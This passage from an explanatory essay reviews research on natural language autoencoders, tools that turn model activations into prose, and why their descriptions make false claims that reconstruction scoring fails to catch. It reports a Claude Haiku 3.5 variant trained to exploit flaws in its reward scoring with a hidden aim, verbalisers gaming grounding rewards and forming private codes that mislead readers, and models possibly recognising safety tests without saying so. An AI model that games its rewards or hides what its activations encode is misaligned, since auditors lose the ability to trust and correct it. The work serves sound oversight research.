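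This loss doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries of the text before each activation, written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They then penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from the style of those summaries. After training on the summaries, the NLAs explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, rising to 60% to 80% after reinforcement learning.

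Even at 80%, a fifth of the variance is missing from the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also give several other warnings:

- The descriptions make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and this rate stays roughly flat during training. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage doesn't mention.
- Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.
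- The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.
- Each NLA reads only one layer, and the choice of layer can determine whether it finds anything.
- Describing every token becomes impractical for texts of more than about 10,000 tokens.

They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

### How a false claim can earn a reward

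The loss compares the original and rebuilt vectors without checking whether the description is true, so a true description and a false one earn the same reward if they lead to the same rebuilt vector. Including a false claim can even earn a higher reward than omitting it. For example, if an activation comes from a passage about a Korean dynasty and the verbaliser names the wrong king, the name still directs the reconstructor towards Korean history, so leaving it out could make the rebuilt vector worse.

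Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this when they deleted claims one at a time. On average, deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims on a related subject increased it more than deleting false claims on an unrelated subject. Both patterns were noisy, and the researchers concluded that the reconstructor is only a weak check on individual claims.

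*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes a test by Zhang and Turner, who started one natural language autoencoder (NLA) from ordinary summaries and another from implausible claims. After training, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%. A language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second's. Those judgements may not be reliable, but the near-equal reconstruction scores suggest that training an NLA for reconstruction does little to stop it from making implausible claims.

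### One false claim and 0.06 degrees

Denamganaï's own experiment, in a draft from October 2026, tests separately whether a description can be used to pick out its activation and whether it can be used to distinguish a true claim about the activation from a false one. The experiment uses a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and one activation from near the end of each of 40 real conversations.

Given a description, the reconstructor picked the right activation from the 40 in 95% of trials, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

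A separate language model then rewrote each description to make one claim false. In one case, it changed only the subject of a user's question, from trademark to copyright. In 60.2% of comparisons, the reconstructor produced a vector closer to the real activation from the original description than from the false one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result could be chance. The false descriptions still picked out the right activation 95% of the time.

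Angles show why the false claims made so little difference:

| Change to the description | Average increase in the angle between the rebuilt and real vectors |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light rewording, with every claim kept | 1.78° |
| Replacement with another activation's description | 23.86° |

The vector rebuilt from an original description is about 22 degrees away from the real one. Changing one token moves the rebuilt vector by only 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. Treating the angles as distances on a flat surface, which is a good approximation here, the new error is √(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees, an increase of just 0.06 degrees.

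A sideways movement isn't surprising, because two unrelated directions in a 3,584-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. Even if the change had moved the vector directly away from the target, it would have added only 1.6 degrees to an error of 22 degrees. Another activation's description differs in many words, so it moves the vector much further.

In the second row of the table, rewording a description without changing its meaning increased the reconstruction error about 30 times as much as making one of its claims false. This may be the table's strongest evidence against using reconstruction to check claims.

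The experiment covers only one NLA, and its comparison with false claims uses only 35 conversations, partly because about half of the attempted edits didn't change the meaning. It also assumes that every original description was true. Since NLAs often invent details, some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would push the result towards 50%. Replacing words at random gave results between 48% and 51%, so the 60.2% may reflect a weak preference for the truth.

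In another respect, the test favors the NLA, because the reconstructor compares each description with the real activation, which a human reader can't do. The claims were also the easiest kind to check, because they were about what was in the conversation. Denamganaï didn't test claims about the model's plans or intentions, which are the ones auditors most want to verify.

### An audit of 1,517 claims

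An earlier, larger audit, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, July 2026), also tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. It covered 1,517 specific claims in descriptions of activations from web text. Dingeto changed each claim, rebuilt the vector from the edited description and measured how far the reconstruction score fell. The original descriptions scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is the score for mismatched activations and 1 is a perfect match.

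Dingeto calls a claim "grounded" if changing it lowers the score by more than a set threshold. Only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. A good score is not evidence for an ungrounded claim, and a grounded claim may still be false.

These figures are lower bounds, because the test often misses information that is in the activation. In a control where the topic was known to be there, a related test detected it only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, the share at the middle threshold would be about 7.5%, which is still very low.

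The score seems to depend mainly on the gist of the text. It held up when the text was paraphrased but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the words that carry the content. Linear probes also recovered specific facts from single activations about a third as well as they recovered the gist. Many of the details may therefore be missing from the activation, and the verbaliser may be making them up to complete its description.

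Dingeto found a different problem in small models trained on made-up stories, where every fact was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, a form of leakage in ordinary English. For example, a verbaliser might write "red" whenever an object is heavy, and the reconstructor might learn to read "red" as "heavy". The reconstructor then recovers the vector correctly, but a person reading the text learns something false about the object's colour. A separately trained reconstructor exposed the codes because its output depended on the true claims but barely on the coded words.

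The larger NLAs show little sign of such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly. In Denamganaï's experiment, when an outside model reworded the descriptions, the rebuilt vector typically moved 2.1% of the distance to another activation's description. The false claims in released NLAs are therefore more likely to be inventions than coded information.

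### Training the model that is being read

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims, but it learned to rearrange its sentences in ways that raised the reward without making more claims grounded. Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the model under study instead. It adds small linear predictors that read the model's activations during training and have to recover chosen facts, such as whether certain words appeared recently in the text:

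loss = error in predicting the next token + w × error of the added predictors

The weight w sets how much the second part matters. The model learns to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. Dingeto checked this with newly trained probes, because the model might have learned an encoding that only the original predictors could read.

On the made-up stories, new probes recovered the chosen facts perfectly, new NLAs stated them correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. When the chosen facts were whether each of 64 particular words appeared in the text, 44% to 46% of the words that a new verbaliser reported were there, compared with about 6% without RECAP.

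The probe was more reliable than the prose descriptions. It ranked true reports above false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. Dingeto also simulated an attacker who inserts the false word that lowers a description's reconstruction score the least. This removed about 87% of the penalty for lying, but the probe still detected the lies with an AUC of 0.952. Without RECAP, the probe did no better than chance against this attack.

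For 64 words, RECAP raised Pythia's prediction error by 0.010 nats, which lowers the probability Pythia gives the correct next token by about 1% and may be only noise. For 512 words, it raised the error by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which lowers that probability by 13% to 18%. The benefit also fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the added predictors stay in use.

These drawbacks may be acceptable, but the method's scope is narrow. RECAP gave the probe no advantage on words that Dingeto hadn't chosen in advance, so an auditor loses the main benefit of an NLA, that its descriptions can include things nobody thought to ask about. The method can't be used on a finished model that its supplier won't retrain. It also shows only what an activation stores. Changing the stored facts barely affected Pythia's behaviour, so a true report could still be irrelevant to what the model did.

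### Whether the descriptions add anything to the text

An auditor usually has the text the model read. If a description only summarises that text, any language model could have written it without the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a model with the full text would probably do well on the tasks they used to track their NLAs' progress.

Denamganaï cites two studies critical of tools that translate activations into prose. Li and colleagues found that a model can solve existing tests of these tools from the text alone, and that the tools' descriptions often reflect knowledge stored in the tool rather than in the model being read. Anurin found that released NLAs act largely as summarisers. One model's reconstructor can use descriptions written by another model's verbaliser, although this loses roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

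A fair test needs information that isn't in the text, such as the secret words in Taboo. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave a Taboo model and the original model the same prompt and subtracted one model's activation from the other's. This should remove most of what they share, including the prompt. Released natural language autoencoders (NLAs) then named the secret word for most of the Taboo models. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the word can't have come from the conversation.

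The method relies on vector arithmetic, which worked poorly on AlphaEarth's vectors but seems to work better on language-model activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined the activations of three words in the pattern "king − man + woman" and had the NLA describe the result. At the best token position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the expected fourth word, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted one. The NLAs did worse than the best existing methods on a harder task, detecting whether harmful training data had made a model misbehave more widely.

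In a more ambitious audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study. AI agents with access to an NLA could discover this hidden aim without seeing the training data, and some of the NLA's descriptions named the study. Giving the agents an SAE didn't reliably help.

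This shows that an NLA can be useful in an audit, but not that the information came from the activations. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the hidden aim, so it had been trained on the same documents and might have drawn on that training instead. The Taboo results are better evidence because the oracles and NLAs that recovered the words had been trained only on the original models and had never learned the secrets.

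### Identifying an activation and explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that there is a more fundamental problem than invented details. Its hypothetical example is an activation described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may be able to find the right vector from the part about the words alone, so the part about the model's decision, which is the actual explanation, could be false without lowering the score.

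Šekrst and Geld accept that explanatory words sometimes affect the rebuilt vector. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but told it that it would be rewarded for even ones. It usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt the vector from both versions, and added the difference to the real activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld reply that a word raises the reconstruction score if it moves the vector to the right place, whether or not the word is true.

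The best defence of NLAs is that their descriptions can be worth following up even when they haven't been proven right. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began, even before the word "vodka", the most obvious clue in the message. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language, a finding that holds whether or not the descriptions were right.

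The arithmetic case is similar. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. A separate method, which estimates how SAE features affect the output, supported this.

Šekrst and Geld agree that this works for ordinary behaviour but point out that independent checks are hardest to find where auditors need them most. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude could recognise a safety test without mentioning it. Descriptions of its activations referred to testing more often in tests than in ordinary coding sessions, and these references did not become more frequent in any of 11 tests after the researchers made the prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that the activations reflect some difference between tests and real use. But the difference could be that test prompts are artificial, and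 the model might register this without representing that it is being tested.

They propose treating each explanatory claim as a prediction. The auditor edits the claim and rebuilds the vector. If the vector doesn't change, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim, and the auditor should mark it as untested. If the vector does change, the auditor can add the difference to the real activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. They would also report claims that identify an activation separately from those that explain it, publish the rate of false claims, and require stricter checks when more is at stake.

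This is a sensible way to use NLAs, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do something similar in their case studies, but the check is weaker than it looks. Adding a "penalty" direction might change the model's answer simply because it works like writing "penalty" in the prompt, even if the original activation contained nothing about rewards. An auditor should therefore also change the input, as the researchers did with "vodka", and check whether the description and the behaviour change together.

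Checking every claim this way would take too long. The description in Denamganaï's trademark example contains nine claims about a single token, so descriptions of ten tokens could contain 90. An auditor can ignore most of them, but should check any claim they plan to act on or repeat to someone else.
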